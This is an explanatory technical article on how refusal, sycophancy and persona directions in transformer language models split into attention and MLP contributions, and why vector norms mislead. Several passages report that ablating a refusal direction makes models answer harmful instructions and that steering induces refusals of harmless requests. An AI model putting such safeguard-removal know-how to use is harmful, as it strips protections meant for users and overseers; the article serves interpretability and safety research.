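# Attention and MLP contributions to safety-relevant directions in language models, and what their norms show

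## What is a behavioural direction, and what are its residual, attention and MLP versions?

A behavioural direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers can use to detect or change a behaviour. The model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which it revises dozens of times before predicting what comes next. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for harmful requests sit mostly to one side of the points for harmless ones, the vector from the harmless group to the harmful group is a candidate direction for refusal. Researchers have computed similar directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for personas (the character or manner a model adopts).

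Safety researchers care about these directions partly because a monitor could track one before the model produces any text, and partly because removing one can disable a safeguard. Most current language models are transformers, which have two kinds of block, attention and MLP. Researchers also want to know which kind produces a direction, so they often measure it in three places and compare the lengths of the three vectors. Whether that comparison answers the question depends on how the three places are connected.

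### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives the token at each position a starting vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds further vectors to it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as "simply the sum" of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no computing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

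A standard layer has two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Each takes the residual stream as input and adds a vector, called its write, to the stream.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a small "value" vector from the stream at each position, takes a weighted average of these vectors over the current and earlier positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that makes it as wide as the stream. Vectors inside a head often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so a direction measured before the output matrix lies in a different space from the stream and can't be compared directly with a direction in the stream. After that matrix, the heads' contributions add up exactly to what the block adds to the stream, as *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*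 (2023) sets out. "Attention output" therefore means the vector after the output matrix.

An MLP expands the vector into a larger set of units, often four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. It handles each token position separately, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes in its review of the architecture. The harmful words in a prompt come before the position where the answer starts, so only attention can carry information about them to that position. An MLP at the final position may then convert the information that the request is harmful into a refusal, so attention does not necessarily produce the refusal itself.

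A normalisation step rescales the copy of the stream that each sublayer receives. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, a simpler variant, divides by their root mean square. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a layer in which the attention block receives the normalised stream and the model adds the block's output to the unnormalised stream. The model then repeats both steps with the MLP. Many accounts leave out normalisation to keep the equations short. This makes little difference in most discussions, but it omits the step that determines how much a vector's size matters.

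With those parts in place, the update rule for one layer is short. Write $x_\ell$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$ at some position, $a_\ell$ for the attention write and $m_\ell$ for the MLP write:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, split each layer's update to the residual stream into two steps, because the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it. The MLP's output therefore depends on the attention output in the same layer. A few models, including GPT-J, run the two sublayers in parallel, which removes that dependence, but both outputs are still added to the stream.

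### The mean-difference recipe

The usual way to find a behavioural direction is to subtract one average from another. Take a set $H$ of prompts that show the behaviour and a set $B$ of prompts that do not, record the same activation on every prompt, and compute

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_\ell(p)$$

The result is the mean-difference direction. Averaging tends to cancel variation between prompts that is unrelated to the behaviour, leaving the differences between the two sets. These include any other differences between the sets, such as topic or phrasing, so the quality of a direction depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

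For refusal, this line of work goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the fixed template tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the model begins its answer. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate vector. They chose among the candidates by their effects on separate validation prompts, without considering vector length. The best vector suppressed refusal when removed and induced refusal when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

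They then ran two experiments with the chosen vector. In the first, they removed it from the residual stream at every layer and position while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of these, but the modified models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. In the second, they added the vector at the layer it came from, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This doesn't distinguish harmful answers from incoherent ones, so they also ran a separate safety classifier on each answer.

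Later work finds more than one refusal-related direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a dominant direction and smaller ones for features such as role-play. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven categories of refusal gave clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). It also reports that steering along any of the eleven raised refusals in nearly the same way, which helps to explain why a single direction works as well as it does.

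### Four operations

These experiments, and most of those that followed, use a small set of operations.

The projection of an activation $x$ onto a direction measures how much of $x$ lies along that direction. It is the dot product $\hat r \cdot x$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. The projection is positive if that part of $x$ points the same way as $\hat r$ and negative if it points the opposite way.

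Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, while the model generates text. Researchers usually multiply an added direction by a strength they tune for each model, and these strengths can differ widely. With directions of length one, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B.

Ablation removes something to see what changes. It can remove a whole write. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) did this by replacing the write of one MLP at a time with zero and measuring how far the projection onto a refusal direction moved. Ablation can also remove only the part of a vector that lies along the direction.

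Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. A researcher might record an attention output on a harmful prompt, insert it while the model processes a harmless one, and check whether the model becomes more likely to refuse.

### One recipe, three places

The mean-difference formula can also be applied outside the residual stream. *DISCO* (2025) defines the vector for any internal site whose output a researcher can record, including whole layers and single heads. Replacing $x_\ell$ in the formula with $a_\ell$ gives the attention version of the direction, and replacing it with $m_\ell$ gives the MLP version. All three vectors have the same number of entries, so one can compute angles between them, project one onto another and compare their lengths.

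Researchers can extract a direction at the input or the output of an attention or MLP block, but only the output isolates what the block contributes. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a study of persona directions, extracts vectors at both points and treats the inputs as functionally equivalent to the residual stream. A vector recorded at the input of an attention block is therefore a measurement of the residual stream, even if the software labels it "attention".

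The three versions can also behave differently in use, so they are not interchangeable. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) estimated refusal directions at several sites in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then added them while the models processed jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal). A direction estimated at the attention output restored refusals, and one from the MLP output worked about as well, but one from the residual stream made the text degenerate. When they applied the same direction at the same strength at two different sites, attack success fell by statistically indistinguishable amounts. On this evidence, the effect depends on where the direction is estimated, not where it is applied. However, this is a single preprint, and its residual-stream result contrasts with that of Arditi and colleagues, whose residual-stream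 directions induced coherent refusals across 13 models. Arditi and colleagues tested plain harmless requests rather than jailbreak prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

### A running total and its increments

Attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream, which is the running total of their outputs plus the embedding. Averaging preserves addition, so the directions add up in the same way: the residual version after a layer equals the residual version before it, plus that layer's attention and MLP versions. Applied layer after layer, this gives an exact sum over the embedding and all the writes. The residual version is usually larger than a single layer's attention version because it is a running total. Much of the confusion about the three versions comes from treating the residual stream as a third contributor.

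The number of terms in the total grows with depth. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) count $2\ell + 1$ terms at the input of layer $\ell$, with layers numbered from zero. These are the embedding and, for every earlier layer, one attention write and one MLP write. At the input of layer 16, the residual version therefore covers 33 terms, only one of which is covered by the attention version measured at layer 15.

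The ratio of the residual version's length to the attention version's length at one layer does not measure how much of the direction attention produced, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has three layers, and harmful and harmless prompts differ along only one axis. In each layer, attention adds 2 units to this difference and the MLP adds nothing. After the third layer, the residual version has length 6 and that layer's attention version has length 2, a ratio of three to one, although attention produced the whole direction. Now suppose instead that the MLPs add 2 units in each of the first two layers and attention adds 2 units only in the third. The lengths are still 6 and 2, but attention produced only a third of the direction.

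In real models, writes do not all point the same way. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units remove information from the stream by writing the negative of what is already there, so a long write may shorten the total. A write can also carry information that adds nothing to the stream. Weng and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that look for a flat boundary between two sets of points, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes on the MLP writes alone separated the prompts better than chance, but adding those writes to the stream left the prompts about as separable as before, or slightly less so. They suggest that the stream already held the information when it reached the MLP.

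Because the stream is a running total, experiments on it are also limited in what they can show about where a direction comes from. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the stream at every layer, which is mathematically the same as stopping the embedding and every sublayer from writing along it. The experiment shows that the models need the direction, but it cannot show which sublayers put it there. Siu and colleagues therefore removed the direction from the outputs of individual sublayers and left the rest of the stream alone.

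The total is an exact record of one run of the model, but it does not predict the effect of changing a term. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a critical note on how researchers talk about transformers, points out that every later sublayer responds to a changed stream through normalisation and non-linear functions, and that later attention blocks also draw on other positions. A vector added at layer 10 therefore does not simply reappear at layer 20 with everything else unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had described the stream as having a "deeply linear structure". The note accepts that the terms are added, but denies that addition alone guarantees steering any effect downstream. Experiments have found that steering often works anyway.

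Arditi and colleagues interpret the length of a mean-difference vector as the distance between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one, at the place where they recorded both. If the residual version of such a refusal direction is ten times as long as the attention version at the same layer, then the two averages are ten times as far apart in the residual stream as in the attention output. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, kept each vector at its original length, but rescaled all vectors to a common length when comparing extraction methods, so that a longer vector would not be mistaken for a better direction.

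## How can a direction be split so that its parts add up?

The residual version of a behavioural direction is the sum of contributions from the embedding and the attention and MLP blocks before it, so researchers can divide it exactly among them. To do this, they only need to record each block's output on the same prompts, without intervening on the model. Each part's projection share is the fraction of the direction that it supplies, and the shares add up to one.

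### From a single prompt to the average

Take one prompt $p$ and one token position in it. Applying the update rule layer after layer gives the stream that enters layer $L$:

$$x_L(p) = e(p) + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(a_\ell(p) + m_\ell(p)\big)$$

Here $e(p)$ is the token's embedding, and every write is taken at the same position. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) gives the equivalent sum for any network with ordinary residual connections.

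The sum does not include what blocks wrote at earlier positions. If a later attention block copied some of that content to this position, the copied content counts as that attention block's contribution.

The next step is to average over prompts. For any vector $v$ recorded on every prompt, let $\Delta v$ stand for its mean difference between the two sets of prompts. Since averaging preserves addition,

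$$r = \Delta x_L = \Delta e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(\Delta a_\ell + \Delta m_\ell\big)$$

The parts add up for any two sets of prompts. The non-linear functions inside the blocks don't affect this, because the sum uses only what each block adds to the stream.

The embedding term is often zero. Refusal studies usually read the direction at a fixed template token, which has the same embedding in every prompt, so the two averages cancel. Older models such as GPT-2 also add a vector for the token's position in the text, so their embedding term vanishes only if the two sets of prompts match in length. When Siu and colleagues searched four models for the components that matter to refusal, they did not retain the embedding in any of them.

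At a template token, the first non-zero term must come from an attention layer, because only attention brings information from the instruction to that token. Later MLP terms may still be large.

Persona directions often come from the model's responses instead. *Steering at the Source* averages each activation over all the tokens of a response. The parts still add up to the direction, but $\Delta e$ now reflects the different words in the two sets of responses, so it has to stay in the sum. Every part must also weight the tokens in the same way. Pooling all tokens gives long responses more influence than averaging within each response first.

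### Projection shares

Write $r_c$ for the mean difference of one part $c$, which may be the embedding, an attention write or an MLP write. Its projection share is

$$s_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The dot product measures how far $r_c$ extends along $r$, and dividing by $\lVert r \rVert^2$ expresses that as a fraction of $r$. The parts add up to $r$, so their dot products with $r$ add up to $r \cdot r = \lVert r \rVert^2$, and the shares sum to one.

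In an invented two-dimensional example, one attention block and two MLP blocks together produce the direction $(4, 0)$, whose squared length is 16.

| Part | Mean difference of its write | Dot product with (4, 0) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | (3, 0) | 12 | 0.75 |
| First MLP | (1, 6) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Second MLP | (0, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | (4, 0) | 16 | 1 |

Attention supplies three quarters of the direction, although each MLP write is longer than the attention write. The MLPs write mostly along the second axis, where they cancel each other. In any complete split, the parts' components perpendicular to $r$ must sum to zero.

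A part's share is negative when its mean difference points against the direction, which brings the two averages closer together. The other shares then sum to more than one. Suppose the second MLP had written $(-1, -6)$. The total would be $(3, 0)$, the attention share would be 1, and the two MLP shares would be 1/3 and −1/3. The MLP shares would sum to zero, leaving attention to account for the whole direction, even though each MLP had also moved the averages along it. It is therefore better to report the individual shares than only a total for each kind of block.

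A block with a negative share can still affect the behaviour. Siu and colleagues found negative shares for two MLPs in Qwen3-4B, but when they left these MLPs out of an intervention that suppresses refusal, the attack success rate fell by around 0.1. A share compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, while the intervention removes whatever a block writes along the direction on the current prompt. A block that writes 2 units along the direction on harmful prompts and 3 units on harmless ones has a negative share, but removing what it writes on a harmful prompt still takes away 2 units. This may explain the result in Qwen3-4B.

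Before the formula was used for refusal, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors called features, and the formula measured how much of the rewritten activation an edit had removed. They point out that the weight of a group of features is the sum of its members' weights. The same is true of sublayers, so one can total the attention shares and the MLP shares separately. At a template token, these two totals sum to one. Makelov and colleagues also note that a weight can take any real value, although nearly all of theirs fell between 0 and 1.

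### Splitting an attention block into heads

An attention write is itself a sum over heads. *Steering at the Source* writes it with the output matrix cut into one slice per head:

$$a_\ell = \sum_{h} o_{\ell,h}\, W^{O}_{\ell,h}$$

Here $o_{\ell,h}$ is the short vector that head $h$ computes, and $W^{O}_{\ell,h}$ is its slice of the matrix. Since the multiplication is linear, one can average the short vectors first and multiply afterwards. The share of a head is then

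$$s_{\ell,h} = \frac{\big(\Delta o_{\ell,h}\, W^{O}_{\ell,h}\big) \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

and the shares of a block's heads sum to the share of the block. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads work from the same keys and values. The split still holds, because each head keeps its own slice of the output matrix.

*Steering at the Source* ranks heads by the dot product of each head's contribution with the direction measured at the attention output, rather than with the direction in the residual stream. This score measures how much each head contributes to its own block's output. The resulting ranking can differ greatly from one based on the shares when the block's output is mostly orthogonal to $r$.

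Suppose that the write of $(1, 6)$ in the earlier example came from an attention block with two heads, one writing $(0, 6)$ and the other $(1, 0)$. The first head supplies 36/37, or 97%, of the block's write when scored against that write. When scored against the residual direction $(4, 0)$, the first head supplies nothing, and the second supplies the block's entire share of 0.25. Both scores are correct, but a researcher who wants to know which heads built the residual direction needs the score against that direction.

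Each component's share can be split further in the same way. An attention head averages over positions, so its share is the sum of a part from the user's instruction and a part from the template. An MLP's output is the sum of its hidden units' contributions, each of which is the unit's activation times a fixed output vector.

### Directions that come from training

Not every behavioural direction is a mean difference. A researcher may train a linear probe and use its weight vector as the direction, or adjust a steering vector step by step until it produces the desired behaviour. Call such a vector $w$. The writes do not add up to $w$, but the gap between the two sets of prompts along $w$ still splits exactly:

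$$w \cdot r = \sum_c w \cdot r_c$$

Dividing each term by $w \cdot r$ gives shares that sum to one, if $w \cdot r$ is not zero. The length of $w$ cancels out, and setting $w = r$ gives the ordinary projection share.

These shares show where the separation between the prompt sets comes from, but not why training produced $w$. A probe's direction also depends on variation within each set, so the probe may put weight on an axis where the two averages are equal if that cancels noise on another axis. An optimised steering vector depends on how later layers respond to it, which the earlier writes can't explain.

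The choice of $w$ can greatly change the shares. In the two-dimensional example, a probe direction of $(1, 1)$ gives the same gap of 4 units as $(1, 0)$. The attention share stays at 0.75, but the MLP shares become 1.75 and −1.5 because the probe now includes the second axis. With $w = (0, 1)$ there is no gap, so the shares are undefined. When $w$ is nearly orthogonal to $r$, the denominator is small and the shares can take large positive or negative values. It therefore makes sense to report the cosine similarity between $w$ and $r$ alongside the shares. This similarity may be low for an optimised steering vector, since its training may not involve comparing the two sets of prompts.

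### What breaks the sum

The equations are exact, so if the parts don't add up, the recorded vectors don't match those in the equations. One common cause is an extra normalisation step. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both the input of each attention and MLP block and its output, before adding the output to the stream. The write is the vector after this second normalisation, but software that records the output of the block's last matrix captures the vector before it.

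A constant factor can't correct the mistake, because the normalisation divides by a different number on every prompt. If an MLP's output is twice as long on harmful prompts as on harmless ones but points the same way, the mean difference may be large before normalisation, while the difference in what the MLP adds to the residual stream is practically zero. Siu and colleagues include Gemma 2 2B among their four models, so its shares depend on whether they recorded outputs before or after the normalisation. A researcher can still split a Gemma attention block into heads by recording the divisor for each prompt, applying it and the learned scaling to every head's contribution, and then averaging.

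The direction should be measured in the raw residual stream, because that is what the sublayers' writes add up to. The vectors that *Steering at the Source* extracts at sublayer inputs are unsuitable for this decomposition because they are already normalised.

The parts and the whole must also come from the same token position. Siu and colleagues describe extracting their directions at the last token after the instruction, but they refer to the last instruction token when explaining the shares. This may only be loose wording. If the positions did differ, the shares would not have to sum to one.

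The whole direction and each block's part also need to be computed on the same prompts. If the direction is computed on 256 prompts and a block's part on a different 256, the part belongs to a slightly different direction. The prompts can also end up mismatched by accident, for instance when a script drops prompts that the model failed to refuse, but only in one of the two recordings.

Some models add a bias, which is a constant vector, to a block's output. Because the bias is the same on every prompt, it cancels in a mean difference. It doesn't cancel in a single activation or in the average over harmful prompts alone, so the parts won't add up in those cases unless the biases are included. A split by head then needs a separate term for the bias on the attention output, because that bias belongs to no particular head.

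Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. Some designs add shared experts that process every token. The MLP write is then the combined output of all the experts that ran, each multiplied by its routing weight, so recording only the shared experts misses part of it.

### Models with several residual streams

A few recent models have several residual streams, typically up to four, so the simple sum does not apply to them. *Hyper-Connections* (2024), a paper from ByteDance, introduced this design as an alternative to residual connections. Each sublayer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to all of them with different weights, while a small matrix mixes the streams with each other. Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek then restricted the mixing matrix to make training stable, and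 the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes models that use the restricted version.

The report gives the update as follows, with $X_i$ holding the $n$ streams as rows and $i$ counting sublayers:

$$X_{i+1} = B_i X_i + C_i\, f_i, \qquad f_i = F_i(A_i X_i)$$

$A_i$ contains the reading weights, $C_i$ the writing weights and $B_i$ the mixing weights, while $f_i$ is the sublayer's output. Everything that a sublayer writes passes through all the later mixing matrices. Xie and colleagues unroll the recursion, and in the notation above the streams after $N$ sublayers are

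$$X_N = B_{N-1}\cdots B_0\, X_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} B_{N-1}\cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i\, f_i$$

The parts still add up, but each one is now scaled by the weights applied to it before the point of measurement. Suppose a model has two streams, and a sublayer's output differs by 2 units between harmful and harmless prompts. The sublayer writes to the first stream with weight 1 and to the second with weight 0.5, so the streams receive 2 units and 1 unit. The next mixing matrix keeps 75% of each stream and adds 25% of the other. The sublayer therefore contributes 1.75 units to the difference in the first stream and 1.25 units in the second, rather than its raw output of 2 units.

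In DeepSeek V4 the weights also depend on the input, so the researcher has to multiply each output by its weights on each prompt before averaging. A sublayer that writes the same vector on every prompt can still contribute to the direction if the weights on that vector are larger for harmful prompts. For the same reason, a constant bias no longer cancels.

The embedding still cancels at a template token, at least in the restricted design. Every stream starts as a copy of the embedding (*GHC*, 2026). The restricted mixing matrices have rows that sum to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, and averaging identical copies leaves the embedding unchanged. In the original design the rows need not sum to one, so the embedding can reach later streams at different strengths on different prompts, and its term has to stay in the sum.

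The columns of the restricted matrices should also sum to one, but they do so only approximately because the algorithm that enforces the restriction stops after 20 rounds. If the sums were exact, mixing would leave the average of the streams unchanged, and that average would behave like an ordinary residual stream to which each sublayer adds its output times its mean writing weight. Xie and colleagues measured how the error accumulates across layers in a model with 27 billion parameters and found gains of up to about 1.6, where the exact restriction would give 1. That is far below the nearly 3,000 of the unrestricted design, but the error is still too large to use the average for a decomposition that is meant to be exact.

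Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, tested how much the mixing matters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 43 layers and four streams. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the mixing from layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by 1.9%, but removing it from layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. A decomposition that ignored mixing in the early layers would badly misdescribe the model. Replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by 0.2%, so fixed average matrices might give a reasonable approximation. But that result covers only the mixing weights, and the writing weights also vary between tokens.

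With several residual streams, it is also unclear which direction counts as the residual direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the four streams are identical at the first attention block but have an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 from layer 1 onwards, so directions taken from different streams may differ. One option is to concatenate the four streams into one long vector, to which the share formula applies unchanged. Another is to use the combination that the next sublayer reads, which has the same width as an ordinary residual stream. Interventions need similar adjustments, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts patching and ablation to these models.

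### Checking the reconstruction

Before interpreting any shares, a researcher should add up the parts and compare the result with the direction measured in the stream. The relative error is

$$\frac{\big\lVert r - \sum_c r_c \big\rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

and it should be close to zero. It will rarely be exactly zero, because most models run in low-precision arithmetic and round the stream after each addition. The error can look larger for a mean difference than for a single activation, since $r$ is often a small difference between two large averages.

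The shares can sum to one even when a component is missing, so we also need to compare the vectors. If the second MLP were missing from the two-dimensional example, the remaining shares would still be 0.75 and 0.25, but the remaining writes would add up to $(4, 6)$ instead of $(4, 0)$.

The check also requires summing the contributions of every component. Siu and colleagues report that the components they selected reconstruct 50–63% of the refusal direction, and they attribute the rest to many small contributions from the components they had eliminated. Because a partial sum is expected to fall short, this figure can't confirm that the recordings are right.

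If the parts don't add up to the full direction, checking one layer at a time usually locates the error. The change in the direction across a layer should equal the sum of that layer's attention and MLP parts. A mismatch in every layer points to a general problem, such as recording before a normalisation step, while a mismatch in a single layer suggests a missing or mislabelled output. If every layer matches but the total is still wrong, the embedding term is probably the cause.

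## Why can a longer vector matter less?

A write's projection share depends on its length and on its angle to the direction. If $\theta_c$ is the angle between the write's mean difference $r_c$ and the residual direction $r$, the share is

$$s_c = \frac{\lVert r_c\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\cos\theta_c$$

A raw norm measures a vector's length but not its angle to the direction being studied. The length also depends on things that have little to do with the behaviour, such as the layer, the number of prompts and a few extreme coordinates. Researchers still compare norms, partly because doing so improved on an earlier, cruder way of measuring attention.

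### What norms improved on

An attention head gives each token a weight, and many studies took a large weight to mean that the token mattered. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, objected that the weight is only one of two factors. What a head adds at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$, and $f$ applies the value matrix and then the output matrix. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if $f(x_j)$ is very short. They therefore measured the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, and called the method norm-based analysis.

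They applied it to BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Heads in this model put large weights on the marker that separates two passages, which seems odd because the marker has no content. But the vectors those weights multiply were short. Across heads and layers, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for this marker, so the two factors largely cancelled. The model also reduced the contribution of common words through shorter vectors, not lower weights.

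To test the method, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. They compared these guesses with human judgements. In the best layer, guesses based on norms had an error rate of 25.0, against 29.8 for guesses based on attention weights.

In the same experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the layer with the longest vectors was the best at matching German words to the English word entering the model. When they matched German words to the English word coming out, the layer with the longest vectors had an error rate of 83.0, while the best layer had 41.4. They left the reason for later work. A likely explanation is that the layer aligns input words, so its long vectors don't help with a different task. A norm measures how much a layer writes, regardless of whether that output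 affects a particular behaviour.

The choice of comparison also matters a great deal. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated how much of each token's updated vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, the estimate was 97.1% using attention weights and 85.2% using norms within the attention block. It fell to 22.3% when they included the vector that the residual connection carries past the block, and to 18.8% when they also included normalisation. BERT normalises the running total after each addition, whereas most current chat models normalise only the copy that each sublayer reads (pre-norm). The percentages may not carry over to those models, but attention could look dominant or minor in the same model depending on whether the comparison included the residual stream.

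### Cancellation and alignment

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the attention write was (3, 0) and the two MLP writes were (1, 6) and (0, −6). Together, the three writes add up to the direction (4, 0). The two ways to combine the MLP writes into a single length give very different answers.

| Measure | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of norms | 3 | 12.1 |
| Norm of the sum | 3 | 1 |
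| Projection share | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The sum of norms makes the MLPs look four times as important as attention, while the norm of the sum makes attention look three times as important as the MLPs, which agrees with the shares. The two measures differ because the two MLP writes cancel along the second axis. A sum of norms is never smaller than the norm of the sum, and they are equal only when all the non-zero vectors point the same way.

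A sum of norms also grows when a researcher divides the same output into more parts. Suppose the 32 heads of an attention block each write a vector of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles. The head norms sum to 32, but the block's output has length $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. Summing norms over heads for attention but over whole blocks for MLPs would therefore inflate attention's total.

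Summing the outputs of each kind of sublayer before taking the norm removes the effect of cancellation within a kind, but not between kinds. If attention wrote (3, 5) in total and the MLPs wrote (1, −5), the direction would still be (4, 0) and the shares would still be 0.75 and 0.25. But the norms would be 5.8 and 5.1, so attention and the MLPs would look almost equal. The ratio of the norms approaches one as the parts that cancel get larger, whatever the shares are.

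In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) made a similar objection to norm-based analysis. They found that the vectors an attention block adds together are spread over many directions, especially in early layers, so length alone is a poor guide to how much each one contributes to the total. They instead scored each vector by its distance from the block's output. To test the scores, they deleted the top-ranked tokens and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Their method did better than gradient-based methods and earlier methods of the same kind.

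Sublayer outputs in large chat models can also oppose what is already in the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each sublayer's output and the stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The similarity was mostly positive in the early layers, then tended to be negative for the rest of the first half of the model, which they interpret as erasing information. Around the middle it became positive again, and later layers strengthened what was already there.

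The stream can keep growing while layers erase parts of it. If the stream has length 10 and a write of length 3 has a cosine of −0.1 with it, the new squared length is 100 + 9 − 6 = 103. The write removes some of the old content but still makes the stream longer. These measurements cover whole activations, so they don't show how often writes cancel along a refusal direction. However, they make it risky to assume that a long write adds to what is already there.

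Cancellation can also happen after a component produces its output. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tracked how MLPs change the relative influence of different input tokens on a vector. In both BERT-base and GPT-2, the MLP alone changed these influences considerably, but the residual connection and the next normalisation step undid most of the change. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection carried past the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output.

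### Growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. The attention and MLP writes grow at a similar rate, although attention falls behind from about layer 30. At 4.5% per layer, a write at layer 30 would be about 2.4 times as long as one at layer 10, even if both played the same role in refusal.

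Some growth follows from the architecture alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument for it. Suppose that each of $L$ layers contributes an independent random vector of length 1 with no preferred direction. The expected dot product of any two is zero, so only the squared lengths remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_\ell \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2 = L$$

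The total typically has length $\sqrt{L}$, so a new layer would need to write a vector of about that length to overwrite it.

Theoretical papers on pre-norm models disagree about how fast the residual stream grows with depth. Most describe the variance of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the squared norm when the entries average zero. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth in variance. The abstract of *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth as exponential, but the supporting lemma only places it between linear and exponential. The lemma multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by a factor of the form $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer. If that factor were exact, each layer would add $\sigma$ to the variance, so the variance would grow roughly quadratically and the norm linearly. The lemma also assumes that activations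 and weights are independent and normally distributed, which may not hold in trained models.

If variance grew linearly with depth, the norm would increase about sevenfold over 48 layers, close to the eightfold figure for GPT-2 XL. The two patterns differ more in where the growth happens. With linear growth in variance, the norm doubles between layers 1 and 4 and again between layers 4 and 16. At 4.5% per layer, it doubles about every 16 layers. A correction that assumes one pattern could be badly wrong in a model that follows the other.

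Measurements on newer models also show the stream growing, but not at a single rate. Csordás and colleagues found that the stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew rapidly while the writes grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the writes stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. At the start of training, all sublayers write vectors of about the same expected length because they all read a normalised input. Later layers could learn larger weights to keep up, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that deeper models had higher variance at the last layer in experiments that varied depth while holding width fixed.

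The stream's growth matters because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Suppose an attention block writes a vector of length 2 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 20, the write turns it by about 5.7 degrees. If the stream has grown to 160, the same write turns it by about 0.7 degrees. Normalisation removes the stream's length but keeps its direction, so the later write changes the next sublayer's input much less.

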